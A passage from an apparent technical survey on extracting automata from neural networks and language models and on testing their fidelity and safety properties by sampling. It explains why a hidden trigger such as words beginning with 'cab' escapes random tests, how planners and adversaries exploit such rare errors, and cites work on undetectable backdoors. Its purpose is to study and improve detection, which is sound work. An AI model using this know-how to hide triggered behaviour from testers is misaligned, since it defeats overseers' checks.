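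The baseline for the language models used spectral learning, which finds a weighted automaton by linear algebra. The method fills a table, the Hankel matrix, with the network's output for each prefix (row) followed by each suffix (column). If the full, infinite matrix has rank d, a weighted automaton with d states computes the network's outputs exactly. In practice, the method approximates a finite part of the matrix by one of low rank. With the organisers' settings, the baseline had a larger error than both leading entries on all ten tasks.

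*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same approach for single-layer transformers. The layer computes a weighted average over all the symbols read so far, with weights that depend on the last symbol. The paper rewrites this average as running totals that a recurrent network can update one symbol at a time, then applies spectral learning to that network. But a network that reads from left to right receives the last symbol only at the end, so it would have to keep separate totals for every symbol that might come last.

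The size of the matrix is a greater obstacle. The procedure uses all words up to a chosen length as both prefixes and suffixes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 symbols and a maximum length of two, the matrix has 2.5 billion rows and as many columns, or about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. It would still cover only words of up to four symbols and would not constrain the automaton's behaviour on longer ones.

Agarwal and colleagues also propose a statistical test of whether a model's output distribution is close to that of a weighted automaton. It needs only samples of the model's output, so it would work for proprietary models. The test's distance is the sum of the differences in probability over all words, so rare words hardly affect it.

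According to *Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025), Zhang and colleagues (2024) extracted finite automata directly from transformers, treating the transformer as a black box. They approximated its steps during text generation by an automaton with continuous states, then converted that automaton to a finite one.

Extraction from large fine-tuned models has so far made more progress with descriptions simpler than automata. *J-Miner* (2026) describes a method that turns language models fine-tuned as text classifiers into compact rules, using features from their internal layers. On held-out texts, rules with 16 features agreed with the classifier at least 90% of the time for three of six tasks (text messages, formality and toxicity). For film reviews, the rules needed 32 features to reach 90.2%. These texts came from the same tasks as the classifiers' test data, so the figures don't measure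 how well the rules would match the classifier on texts from elsewhere.

### Handwritten digits as sequences of numbers

Hong and colleagues extracted register automata from an LSTM and a transformer trained to distinguish handwritten 1s from other digits. The images come from MNIST, a standard collection, and the networks receive each one as a sequence of the average brightness of its rows, from top to bottom. The LSTM has a balanced accuracy of 98.6% and the transformer 98.5%.

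Their learner also found an automaton with four states, one register and seven transitions. Its balanced accuracy of 95.4% apparently measures agreement with the correct labels rather than with either network. In a separate experiment on fidelity, an automaton had to pass the 600-sample check and be stable under small changes to the input.

They ran that experiment for both networks with five ways of measuring how much a sequence has changed. The ten runs on MNIST ended as follows:

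| Allowed change to the sequence | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Last number only | automaton accepted | automaton accepted |
| Sum of changes to all numbers | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| One number replaced | network unstable | network unstable |
| One number inserted, deleted or replaced | network unstable | inconclusive |
| Stretching or compressing the sequence, with small changes to the numbers | network unstable | network unstable |

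"Network unstable" means that the search found a small change that altered both the network's answer and the automaton's. Both accepted automata agreed with their networks on at least 95.2% of the sampled sequences. Their stability is a limited result because it covers only changes of less than one unit, on a scale from 0 to 255, to the brightness of the bottom row, which is normally blank in MNIST images.

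Acceptance also depends on the mix of images in the reference distribution. Hong and colleagues trained the networks on equal numbers of 1s and other digits, but only about 11% of the MNIST training images are 1s. Suppose an automaton disagrees with the network on 1% of the 1s and 7% of the other digits. If the reference distribution has equal numbers of both, the disagreement rate is 4%, and the automaton passes the 600-sample check about nine times in ten. With MNIST's original proportions, the rate is 6.3%, and the same automaton passes only about one time in ten.

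The search for unstable inputs also provided evidence about sequences outside the sample. An altered sequence that changed the automaton's answer but not the network's was a counterexample. Across the 19 benchmarks, the runs that reached a conclusion produced 1,837 such counterexamples. Of these, 358 differed from the sampled sequence only in the last number, by less than 1.

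## Why rare safety-critical disagreements go undetected

Hong and colleagues found those counterexamples by searching near sequences they had already sampled. A random sample alone can easily miss a disagreement confined to rare words, and one can calculate the probability of missing it.

### A disagreement behind a trigger

Suppose a network reads words over an alphabet of 20 letters and agrees with its extracted automaton on every word, except those that begin with cab. On all of these, it gives the opposite answer. The test words come from the distribution that Ye and colleagues use, with μ = 0.01, so the average word has 99 letters. To produce the first letter of the trigger, the sampler has to continue instead of stopping (probability 0.99) and then pick c out of 20 letters. The same applies to a and b, so the disagreement rate is

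d = (0.99/20)³ ≈ 0.00012,

or about one word in 8,200.

With ε = δ = 0.005, the first sampling check in L\* uses 1,199 words. The probability that none of them begins with cab is (1 − d)^1199, or about 86%. If none does, the check accepts the automaton. This is correct by the check's standard, because d is about a fortieth of the tolerance ε.

Each further letter in the trigger divides the disagreement rate by about 20:

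| Letters in the trigger | Disagreement rate | Chance that 1,199 words include the trigger | Words needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | almost 100% | 60 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 95% | 1,200 |
| 3 | 0.012% | 14% | 24,700 |
| 6 | 1.5 in 100 million | 2 in 100,000 | 204 million |
| 10 | 9 in 100 trillion | 1 in 10 billion | 34 trillion |

At 10,000 words a second, the test in the last row would take more than a hundred years.

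A disagreement is also more likely to go undetected if it depends on a specific combination of symbols in a specific place. If cab had the same effect anywhere in a word, it could appear in almost a hundred places in the average word, and the disagreement rate would be about 1.2%. A sample of 1,199 words would then contain 14 or 15 disagreements on average, and the check would almost certainly reject the automaton.

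### The rule of three

A tester who has seen no disagreements can get an upper limit on d by solving the PAC formula for a single check, N = (1/ε) ln(1/δ), for ε. With δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3, which gives the rule of three: if N independent tests show no disagreement, the disagreement rate is at most about 3/N, with 95% confidence.

The rule is well known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report operations on more than 30 patients without complications. A surgeon who has operated on 100 patients without a death can claim only that the risk of death is probably below 3%.

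If a tester samples 1,199 words and finds no disagreement, the upper limit on the disagreement rate is 0.25%, about 20 times the true rate in the cab example. Lowering the limit to one in a billion takes three billion words without a disagreement, or about 4.7 billion if one disagreement turns up.

### The argument over ultra-reliable software

Engineers who assess aircraft software have long dealt with numbers of this size. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. At that limit, the system runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails, which is about 1.14 million years with one copy or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. By the rule of three, demonstrating this reliability through testing without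 failures would take three times as long.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but engineers can test quickly. If a test takes a tenth of a second and the system receives one input an hour in real use, the expected time to the first failure in testing falls from 1.14 million years to about 32 years. With one input a month, it falls to 16 days. They doubt that this helps with real-time systems, because slower systems usually take longer to process each input. Someone also has to determine whether each output is correct.

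Fidelity tests come closer to this exception than flight software does. A tester can run the network and the automaton as fast as the hardware allows, and only needs to compare their answers, without knowing which is correct. At 10,000 words a second, testing three billion words takes about three and a half days. For a small network, it is therefore feasible to test for a disagreement rate as low as one in a billion, but the result applies only to the chosen reference distribution.

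Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject the common reading that their earlier paper set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate. They write that faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that this made other doubts more important, such as whether the test equipment and the procedure for judging the outputs are trustworthy. For an extracted automaton, the choice of test words is probably the largest such doubt.

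#### Correcting errors one at a time

L\* corrects its hypothesis after every counterexample, but the remaining disagreements may not soon become negligible. Littlewood and Strigini report a similar problem in software testing, with data from a command and control system whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. The system kept improving, but each improvement took proportionally more testing. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70.

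Their explanation is that faults causing frequent failures show up first, so the remaining faults cause failures less and less often. They cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation. Random counterexamples in L\* follow the same pattern. In Muškardin's run on the third Tomita grammar, PAC sampling needed 13 tests to find the first two counterexamples and 33,929 to find the next.

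#### Combining several programs

Another way to reach very low failure rates is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli object that independence is an assumption, and that measuring how often versions fail together takes as much testing as measuring the failure rate of the whole system. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would imply.

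An extracted automaton is a weak independent check on the network. L\* builds it from the network's answers, so it copies many of the network's errors.

### What prior evidence and proof can save

The rule of three uses only the test results. An assessor with other evidence can use it to choose a prior distribution, which gives the plausibility of each failure rate before the test, and then update that distribution with the test results using Bayes' theorem.

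Littlewood and Strigini first consider an assessor with no prior knowledge. After a period without failures, this assessor should expect only an even chance of getting through another period of the same length without one. By the same reasoning, an automaton that has agreed with the network on 1,199 words has about an even chance of agreeing on the next 1,199. But there is more than one way to express "no prior knowledge" mathematically, and with the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, the chance is about 71%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting advice when an event has not yet occurred, and recommends using any real information available.

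Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, show how much such information can save. Their example is a self-driving car that should cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers, whose rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. The rule of three requires 275 million miles without a death. In their method, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the car already meets a stricter design goal g, here a hundredth of the human rate. Many prior distributions fit this statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. In this example, that prior puts probability θ on the goal g itself and the rest just above the rate b that the assessor wants to rule out. For 95% confidence, Bayes' theorem then gives, to a close approximation,

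N = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (b − g).

The car must drive 69 million miles without a death if θ = 90%, and 476 million if θ = 10%, which is more than the rule of three requires.

For an automaton with b at one in a billion, g at one in 100 billion and θ = 90%, the formula gives about 755 million words instead of three billion. With θ = 95%, it gives zero, because the assessor already has the required confidence. The reduction comes entirely from the prior belief, so that belief needs separate evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that the method could make testing feasible where confidence is already relatively high.

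For a car, that confidence might come from a simple emergency system that engineers have verified separately. Trained networks rarely have anything comparable. Muškardin's randomised suite found errors in six of seven networks with perfect test scores, which gives little reason to start with 90% confidence that the next automaton is almost perfectly faithful.

These Bayesian calculations usually assume independent tests. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025), which generalises the worst-case method, cites earlier results in which small departures from independence had a large effect. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), if the prior evidence is weak and the tests may be correlated, a long run without failures can eventually reduce a cautious assessor's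 confidence. A tester can draw words independently by computer, but words from usage logs are often correlated because one user may enter many similar ones.

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs, but it doesn't remove the need for testing. Littlewood and Strigini point out that proofs can contain mistakes, and that they apply to a formal description of the product, which may differ from the product itself. The second problem is unavoidable in extraction because the automaton is the formal description. A proof about the automaton applies to the network only to the extent that testing has shown the two agree.

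### What a safety proof transfers

If a model checker has proved that the automaton H accepts no forbidden word, then H and the network R disagree on every forbidden word that R accepts. The probability that R accepts a forbidden word drawn from D is therefore at most ε, and this bound is only as certain as the sampling check used to establish it.

In the cab example, suppose the forbidden words are exactly those that begin with cab. The automaton rejects all of them, as the model checker proves, but the network accepts them all. The sampling check has an 86% chance of finding no disagreement in 1,199 words. If it finds none, the tester concludes that at most 0.25% of words drawn from D lead to a violation. That conclusion is correct, since the actual figure is 0.012%, but the network still violates the property on every forbidden word.

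The tester could have reached the same figure without an automaton, by checking the network's answers on the 1,199 words directly against the property. If none is a violation, the rule of three again gives 0.25%, so the proof doesn't improve the bound under D. The automaton is still useful because a program can search it completely for possible violations.

### From test words to words in use

The words that the network meets in use may follow a different distribution, D′. Let M be the largest value of D′(w)/D(w) over all words w, so that no word is more than M times as likely in use as in testing. Adding up the probabilities of all words on which H and R disagree gives

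Σ D′(w) ≤ M · Σ D(w) ≤ Mε.

The disagreement rate in use, and with it the rate of violations, is therefore at most Mε.

Suppose the words in use follow D, except that one in 100 begins with cab, perhaps because cab stands for a common sequence of commands. The ratio is then 0.01/0.00012, so M is about 82, and the disagreement rate rises 82-fold, from 0.012% to 1%. The tester, who knows only that the rate under D is probably below 0.5%, can guarantee only that the rate in use is below 82 × 0.5%, or 41%. To guarantee a rate below 0.5% in use, the tester would have to make ε 82 times smaller. With δ = 0.005, a single check would then need about 87,400 words instead of 1,060.

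If D assigns zero probability to a word that occurs in use, M is infinite and there is no bound. For example, Mayr and colleagues' PAC guarantee in the TAYSIR competition covered only words of 22 symbols, so it gives no bound for words of 21 symbols.

M can also be infinite when D gives every word a positive probability. Suppose the tester draws words with μ = 0.01, but words in use follow the same kind of distribution with μ = 0.001, so they average 999 letters instead of 99. A particular word of 1,000 letters is then about 850 times as likely in use as in testing, and the ratio grows without limit as words get longer. If the two distributions are swapped, M is only 10, which is the ratio for the empty word. Testing on long words therefore gives some assurance about short ones, but not the reverse. If M is infinite only because of very long words, the tester can leave those out when calculating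 M and add their total probability under D′ to the bound.

All of this requires knowing D′ well enough to calculate M. When Zhao and colleagues consider moving a self-driving car from one city to another, they replace the ratio with the assessor's confidence that the new city is no more dangerous than the old one. After 69 million miles without a death in the first city, an assessor who is fully confident needs no further testing in the second. One who is 99% confident needs about 19 million more miles there, and one who is 80% confident needs about 170 million, which is more than the original claim required.

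### Harmless and dangerous disagreements

The disagreement rate weights words only by their probability, regardless of how serious an error on them would be. For example, one automaton might disagree with the network on 0.4% of words, always by accepting a harmless word that the network rejects. Another might disagree only on words that begin with cab, which are forbidden but which the network accepts. A check of 1,199 random words has less than a 1% chance of finding no disagreement for the first automaton and an 86% chance for the second, so it is far more likely to pass the automaton that hides the network's safety fault.

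One could weight each disagreement by the harm it would cause. The expected harm per word is then at most ε times the greatest possible harm. If the worst disagreement is a million times as harmful as an ordinary error, ε must be one in a billion to keep the expected harm below that of one ordinary error per thousand words, which again requires three billion tests.

A tester may not even have kept the data needed to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. An unnecessary intervention is a false alarm, and a missing one may lead to a crash. Operating records sometimes show only that the monitor failed, without distinguishing the two. Salako and Muhammad find that conclusions from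 such records can be dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to use the records conservatively.

A simple count of disagreements also ignores which machine accepts. Hong and colleagues' check allows 30 disagreements in 600 sequences. Only disagreements in which the network accepts and the automaton rejects can undermine a safety proof about the automaton, but the automaton would pass even if all 30 were of this kind.

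### Inputs that someone selects

So far, we have assumed that the words the network receives in use come from a distribution that does not depend on its errors. But a planning program that uses the network to judge possible courses of action may favor those the network misjudges, even though nobody designed it to.

Suppose the planner draws 10,000 candidate words from D, discards those that the network rejects, and carries out whichever remaining word scores best on its objective. If the words that begin with cab are forbidden shortcuts, they may well score better than any permitted word. If so, the planner chooses one whenever the 10,000 candidates include one, which happens about 70% of the time. The network errs on 0.012% of words drawn from D, but the planner acts on an error in about 70% of its runs, almost 5,800 times as often.

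The change-of-distribution bound also applies to a planner that chooses among K independent draws from D. The planner can choose the word w only if w is among the draws, which has probability at most K · D(w), so M is at most K. For K = 10,000 and ε = 0.005, the bound Mε is 50, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. The tester would need a tolerance of one in two million, and about 10.6 million words in a single check, to guarantee that the planner acts on a disagreement at most 0.5% of the time. M can be much larger for a planner that searches more effectively than by random draws.

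An adversary who knows the trigger can use it every time, so the disagreement rate on the adversary's inputs is 100%. One who doesn't know it can search by random sampling, as the tester did, and would need about 8,200 words on average to find a trigger of three letters and 68 million to find one of six. The adversary can keep sampling long after the tester has stopped, and needs to find only one word that works, because it can be reused. Better black-box tests can't always solve the problem either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes cryptographic constructions that produce altered models that no efficient test can distinguish from honestly trained ones by queries alone.

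## Checks aimed at a safety property or at rare inputs

Random sampling misses rare violations because nearly all the words it tests are harmless. But a tester usually knows which words a safety property forbids, and can use that to decide what the automaton should describe or which words to test.

### Learning only the violations

*On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Visca and Yovine, 2020) uses L\* to learn the set of violations (words that the network accepts but the property forbids) without building an automaton for the network's whole language. The property can be any program that decides whether a word is allowed.

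1. For a membership query, run both the network and the property on the word. The answer is "yes" only if the network accepts the word and the property forbids it.
2. Build a hypothesis from these answers in the usual way.
3. For an equivalence query, draw words from the reference distribution and compare the hypothesis with the answers from step 1.
4. Correct the hypothesis after a disagreement. Stop when it passes the check or exceeds a size limit.

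If the final automaton accepts nothing and has passed its check, then under the usual PAC guarantee, a word drawn from the reference distribution has probability at most ε of being both forbidden and accepted by the network. If the automaton accepts any word, the network certainly violates the property, because L\* creates an accepting state only after a membership query is answered "yes". The words that received this answer are confirmed violations. The automaton's other accepted words are only predicted violations, so the tester has to run the network on each one before reporting it.

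An empty result is no stronger than the result of plain random testing. L\* starts with the empty word and the single symbols. If none of them is a violation, the first hypothesis rejects every word, and the sampling check looks for a violation among random words. If it finds none, the procedure ends. With 1,199 random words, the procedure has the same 86% chance as before of missing a network that accepts every word beginning with the forbidden cab. The automaton becomes useful only after the first violation, when L\* searches for related ones.

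Mayr and colleagues tried the procedure on six networks, usually with five runs per setting:

| Network | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of bracket, 100% test accuracy | Accepts only balanced words | No violation in up to 239,659 words |
| The same network | Two properties that the word already breaks | Violations in every run, the first within a second on average |
| Two kinds of bracket, 99.6% test accuracy | Accepts only balanced words | Violations in some runs |
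| Web shop, no test errors | No purchase with an empty cart | Violations, the first after 0.7 to 3.9 seconds on average |
| The same network | No two purchases in a row | Violations, the first after 37 to 81 seconds on average |
| Cruise control, 0.09% test errors | No braking before any acceleration | No violation in up to 66,847 words |
| File-system logs, 98.35% test accuracy | No log counts as normal if it has a symbol seen only in abnormal logs | Violations in every run, the first after 1.3 to 5.6 seconds on average |
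| The same network | Normal logs contain two particular symbols at most five times in total | No violation in up to 8,295 words |
| DNA sequences, 100% accuracy | T and A outnumber C and G in a certain stretch of six letters | No violation in up to 105,967 words |

The web-shop violations were expected, because Mayr and colleagues had planted faulty sequences in the training data. The log classifier is better evidence for the method, because every run of the method found sequences that the classifier wrongly classified as normal, even though it had missed no abnormal logs in a test set of 33,600 logs.

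The same network can pass one run of the check and fail another. For the network with two kinds of bracket, the five runs with ε = δ = 0.005 took 24.5 seconds on average, and the longest took 122.4. The other four therefore took less than 0.03 seconds together, which suggests that they accepted the network while the fifth found a violation. In the test for two purchases in a row, one run ended after 0.002 seconds and presumably also accepted the network. The PAC guarantee allows this if violations are rarer than ε, but someone who ran the check only once could easily have missed the fault.

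An empty result is also stronger evidence about the network when the sample contains more forbidden words. If the random logs had 20 symbols, each equally likely to be any of the 29 in the alphabet, only about one log in 560 would contain the two particular symbols more than five times in total. The smallest check, with 600 words, would then have included about one forbidden word. For DNA, about two thirds of uniformly random sequences are forbidden, so the largest check included around 70,000 of them.

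The cruise-control network shows why learning the violations directly can be better than extracting an automaton first. Mayr and colleagues also extracted seven automata for this network's whole language, and five of them accepted forbidden words. But in two million random words, they found no forbidden word that both the network and one of these automata accepted, so the violations were probably errors of the automata.

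### Comparing three ways to check a property

*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* avoids such false alarms in another way, by running the network on every forbidden word that the model checker finds in a hypothesis. The study compares this property-directed method with two simpler ones. One tests the network on random words and checks its answers against the property. The other checks the property only after it has finished extracting an automaton.

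The researchers generated 30 random automata with up to 30 states and five symbols, and trained an LSTM on each until it classified more than 95% of its training words correctly. For each automaton, they made up to five specifications by making some of its rejecting states accepting, which gave 138 specifications. A violation is a word that the network accepts and the specification rejects. All methods used a tolerance and failure probability of 0.0005 and had ten minutes per specification.

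| Method | Specifications with a violation found | Average time | Average length of the violation | Average runs of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 | 92 s | 111 symbols | 286,063 |
| Extraction first | 30 | 444 s | 7 symbols | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed | 109 | 21 s | 11 symbols | 28,318 |

Extracting the automaton first was clearly the worst approach. Its automata averaged 319 states, compared with 26 for the property-directed method, because they had to describe parts of the network unrelated to the property.

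The comparison with random testing is less clear. The property-directed method was more than four times as fast, but random testing found violations of at least 13 specifications for which the property-directed method found none. Random testing was allowed 16.6 million words, a sample size set by Hoeffding's inequality, while the first sampling check in the property-directed method takes about 16,600. Since a single violation ends the test, about 15,200 words would have been enough for the same guarantee. With equal sample sizes, random testing would have been faster on networks that pass, but might have found fewer violations.

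These violations were also not very rare, since random testing found one for 88% of the specifications. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how the methods compare when violations occur once in a billion words.

Once the automaton has led to a violation, it can also help show which part of the word matters. Random testing alone would have returned one long word without this information. In one case, the network accepted the forbidden word abcee, and the hypothesis had a loop that read abce. The researchers repeated the loop between 1 and 100 times before the final e, and every resulting word was also a violation. They automated this search and counted a loop as a faulty pattern if more than 20 of the 100 repetitions gave violations. They found such patterns for 81 of the 109 violations.

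On a second task, the networks had to recognise chains of contacts between people, with data from schools, workplaces and other places. All three methods found violations in all seven networks. The property-directed method took 0.41 seconds on average and random testing took 0.48, while extracting an automaton first took 656 seconds. The property-directed and extraction methods always found violations two symbols long. Those found by random testing averaged 13 symbols, but one violation of 71 symbols raised that average, and the other six had between two and seven.

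### Weighting the test words

In importance sampling, the tester draws words from a distribution Q that favours suspicious words, and corrects for this when counting the disagreements. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the general formula. For the disagreement rate, it becomes

d ≈ (1/N) · Σ D(w)/Q(w),

where the sum runs over the sampled words on which the automaton and the network disagree. A word that is ten times as likely under Q as under the reference distribution D counts only a tenth as much. The estimate is correct on average if Q can produce every word on which the two disagree.

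Words that begin with cab have a total probability of about 0.00012 under D. Suppose Q gives them a total probability of ½ and otherwise keeps D's proportions. Each disagreement on such a word then has a weight of 0.00024. Of 1,000 test words, about 500 begin with cab, with a standard deviation of 16, so the standard error of the estimate is about 3% of its value. Plain sampling would need 8.2 million words for the same precision.

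The tester must already know about cab to build this Q. The small standard error is also misleading if there is a second trigger. Suppose the network also disagrees with the automaton on every word that begins with bed, which doubles the disagreement rate. Only about 500 of the test words do not begin with cab, and there is a 94% chance that none of them begins with bed. If none does, the estimate is about half the true rate but still appears to be accurate to 3%.

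Stratified sampling divides the words into groups of known probability, tests each group separately, and weights the results by those probabilities. If the groups are the 8,000 possible combinations of the first three letters, testing one word per group is certain to reveal any trigger like cab. Random sampling needs 24,700 words for a 95% chance of finding a particular trigger. Six-letter triggers require 64 million groups, so the number of tests grows exponentially, as it does for conformance suites.

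A safety property already defines a useful group, the forbidden words. If these have a total probability φ under D, and the network rejects N words drawn at random from among them, the rule of three gives

Pr[the network accepts a forbidden word] ≤ 3φ/N,

with 95% confidence. If the forbidden words are those that begin with cab, 1,199 rejected words would put the limit at about three in ten million, while ordinary sampling gives 0.25%. In the example where the network accepts all of these words, the first test would already expose the fault.

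This test works well if a program can generate forbidden words in the right proportions and calculate φ. For a regular property, the program can use an automaton that accepts the forbidden words. The test doesn't need an extracted automaton, and it doesn't measure fidelity on the permitted words.

*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* tried a related method for robustness checks, where only small changes to a given word matter. One sampler built an automaton for all the permitted changes and drew words from it, while another changed the word directly at random. On two simple languages, the first sampler took 32.5 seconds on average, the second took 24.0, and the property-directed method took 15.7. None of them found an error, so the results compare their speed but not their ability to detect faults.

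### Tests from small changes

Mutation-based testing checks for ways the hypothesis might be wrong. A program makes mutants, which are copies of the hypothesis with one small change each. For each mutant, it looks for words that the mutant and the hypothesis classify differently. If the network agrees with the hypothesis on such a word, the network cannot be equivalent to that mutant.

The two-state automaton for an even number of a's has six simple mutants. Two change whether a state accepts, and four redirect a transition to the other state. The five words of the W-method's suite for k = 0 rule out all six, but the earlier faulty system also passed them, although it wrongly rejects bbb. To find that fault, the program would have to include mutants with the right kind of additional states. Passing the tests rules out all the listed mutants but does not bound the disagreement rate.

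One can also change the test words instead of the automaton. Hong and colleagues did this for extracted register automata by searching close to sampled sequences. This helps when disagreements lie near ordinary inputs, but it can miss a trigger that differs from every sampled word in many places.

### Estimating rare outputs of language models

A tester who does not know the trigger can try to use the network to find a good Q. Wu and Hilton tested this on transformers with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a particular token, out of 48,262, would be the network's most likely next token when inputs were drawn at random from a fixed distribution. They first measured these probabilities by running each network on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method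 to 65,536 runs.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. One calculates how much each input token tends to raise the target token's score, then samples the helpful tokens more often, independently at each position. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk that favours inputs with a high score, so it can also find combinations of tokens that raise the score together. The first worked better on smaller networks and the second on larger ones.

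Two further methods fit a probability distribution to the network's internal values or output scores and calculate how often the target token would score highest under that distribution. They do not need to find an input that produces the rare output. Importance sampling was more accurate overall, but Wu and Hilton point out that it can fail when finding a suitable input is very hard. Their example is a network that computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but one can still estimate the output's probability by treating the hash as random.

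Importance sampling also often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, try to avoid this with multilevel splitting, which reaches a rare event in steps. For example, an event with a probability of one in a million can be reached in six steps that each have a probability of one in ten. At each step, their method keeps the internal vectors that come closest to producing the target token, copies them, and moves the copies slightly.

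The newer method often did better than the strongest earlier one when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate. Neither method gives a guaranteed upper limit, because both rely on a simplified distribution of the network's internal vectors.

These two studies did not compare networks with extracted automata. In principle, the search could look for disagreement with an automaton instead of the target token, but it would need some measure of how close a word is to causing a disagreement. The network's output score could be that measure if ca alone already moved it towards the wrong answer. If the score changes only after all of cab, gradients and intermediate steps are unlikely to lead to the trigger.

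Other recent methods concern a language model's random outputs and do not carry over directly to an acceptor that always gives the same answer to the same word. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to one query. It changes the model's internal values to make harmful answers more common, samples from the altered model and reweights the results. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the highest risks among tested queries to predict the highest risks among many more queries. An acceptor's risk on any word is either 0 or 1, so there is no trend to extrapolate before the first disagreement.

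*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often prompts from a fixed distribution cause extreme resource use. Across 12 language models, the estimates varied considerably between models and between prompt distributions, so a tester still needs to choose the right distribution, even with a better estimator. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) ranks prompts by how promising they look for further tests, instead of estimating probabilities. This can help a tester find failures, but finding none would not give an upper limit on their frequency.

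### Combining tests

A tester can add directed tests without losing the PAC guarantee by keeping a full, fresh random sample from D, because extra tests can only make more hypotheses fail. If the total number of tests is fixed, directed tests replace random ones and weaken the bound. If no test finds a disagreement, 1,000 random words give an upper limit of 0.3% on the disagreement rate, while 500 random words and 500 directed ones give 0.6%. Passing a complete conformance suite also rules out every system that differs from the hypothesis and has at most k extra states, however rarely the disagreement would occur under D.

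There is some experimental evidence that combining methods finds more faults. Weiss and colleagues' white-box search needed a few random words to start on some of the Tomita grammars. In the comparison on 138 specifications, random testing and the property-directed method together must have found violations of at least 122, but the totals do not show whether the property-directed method found any that random testing missed.

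The same researchers later tried three sources of test words within the property-directed method, with a limit of 300 seconds per specification. Uniformly random symbols revealed violations of 94 specifications in an average of 89 seconds. Words generated from the hypothesis, both accepted and rejected, revealed violations of 109 in an average of 38 seconds. A search guided by the network's own output, which favoured words near the border between acceptance and rejection, revealed violations of only 30 in an average of 177 seconds. Directed tests can therefore do much worse than random ones if the guide is poor. None of these experiments measured how many more faults a tester would find by combining random samples, complete conformance suites and property-directed tests on the same networks.
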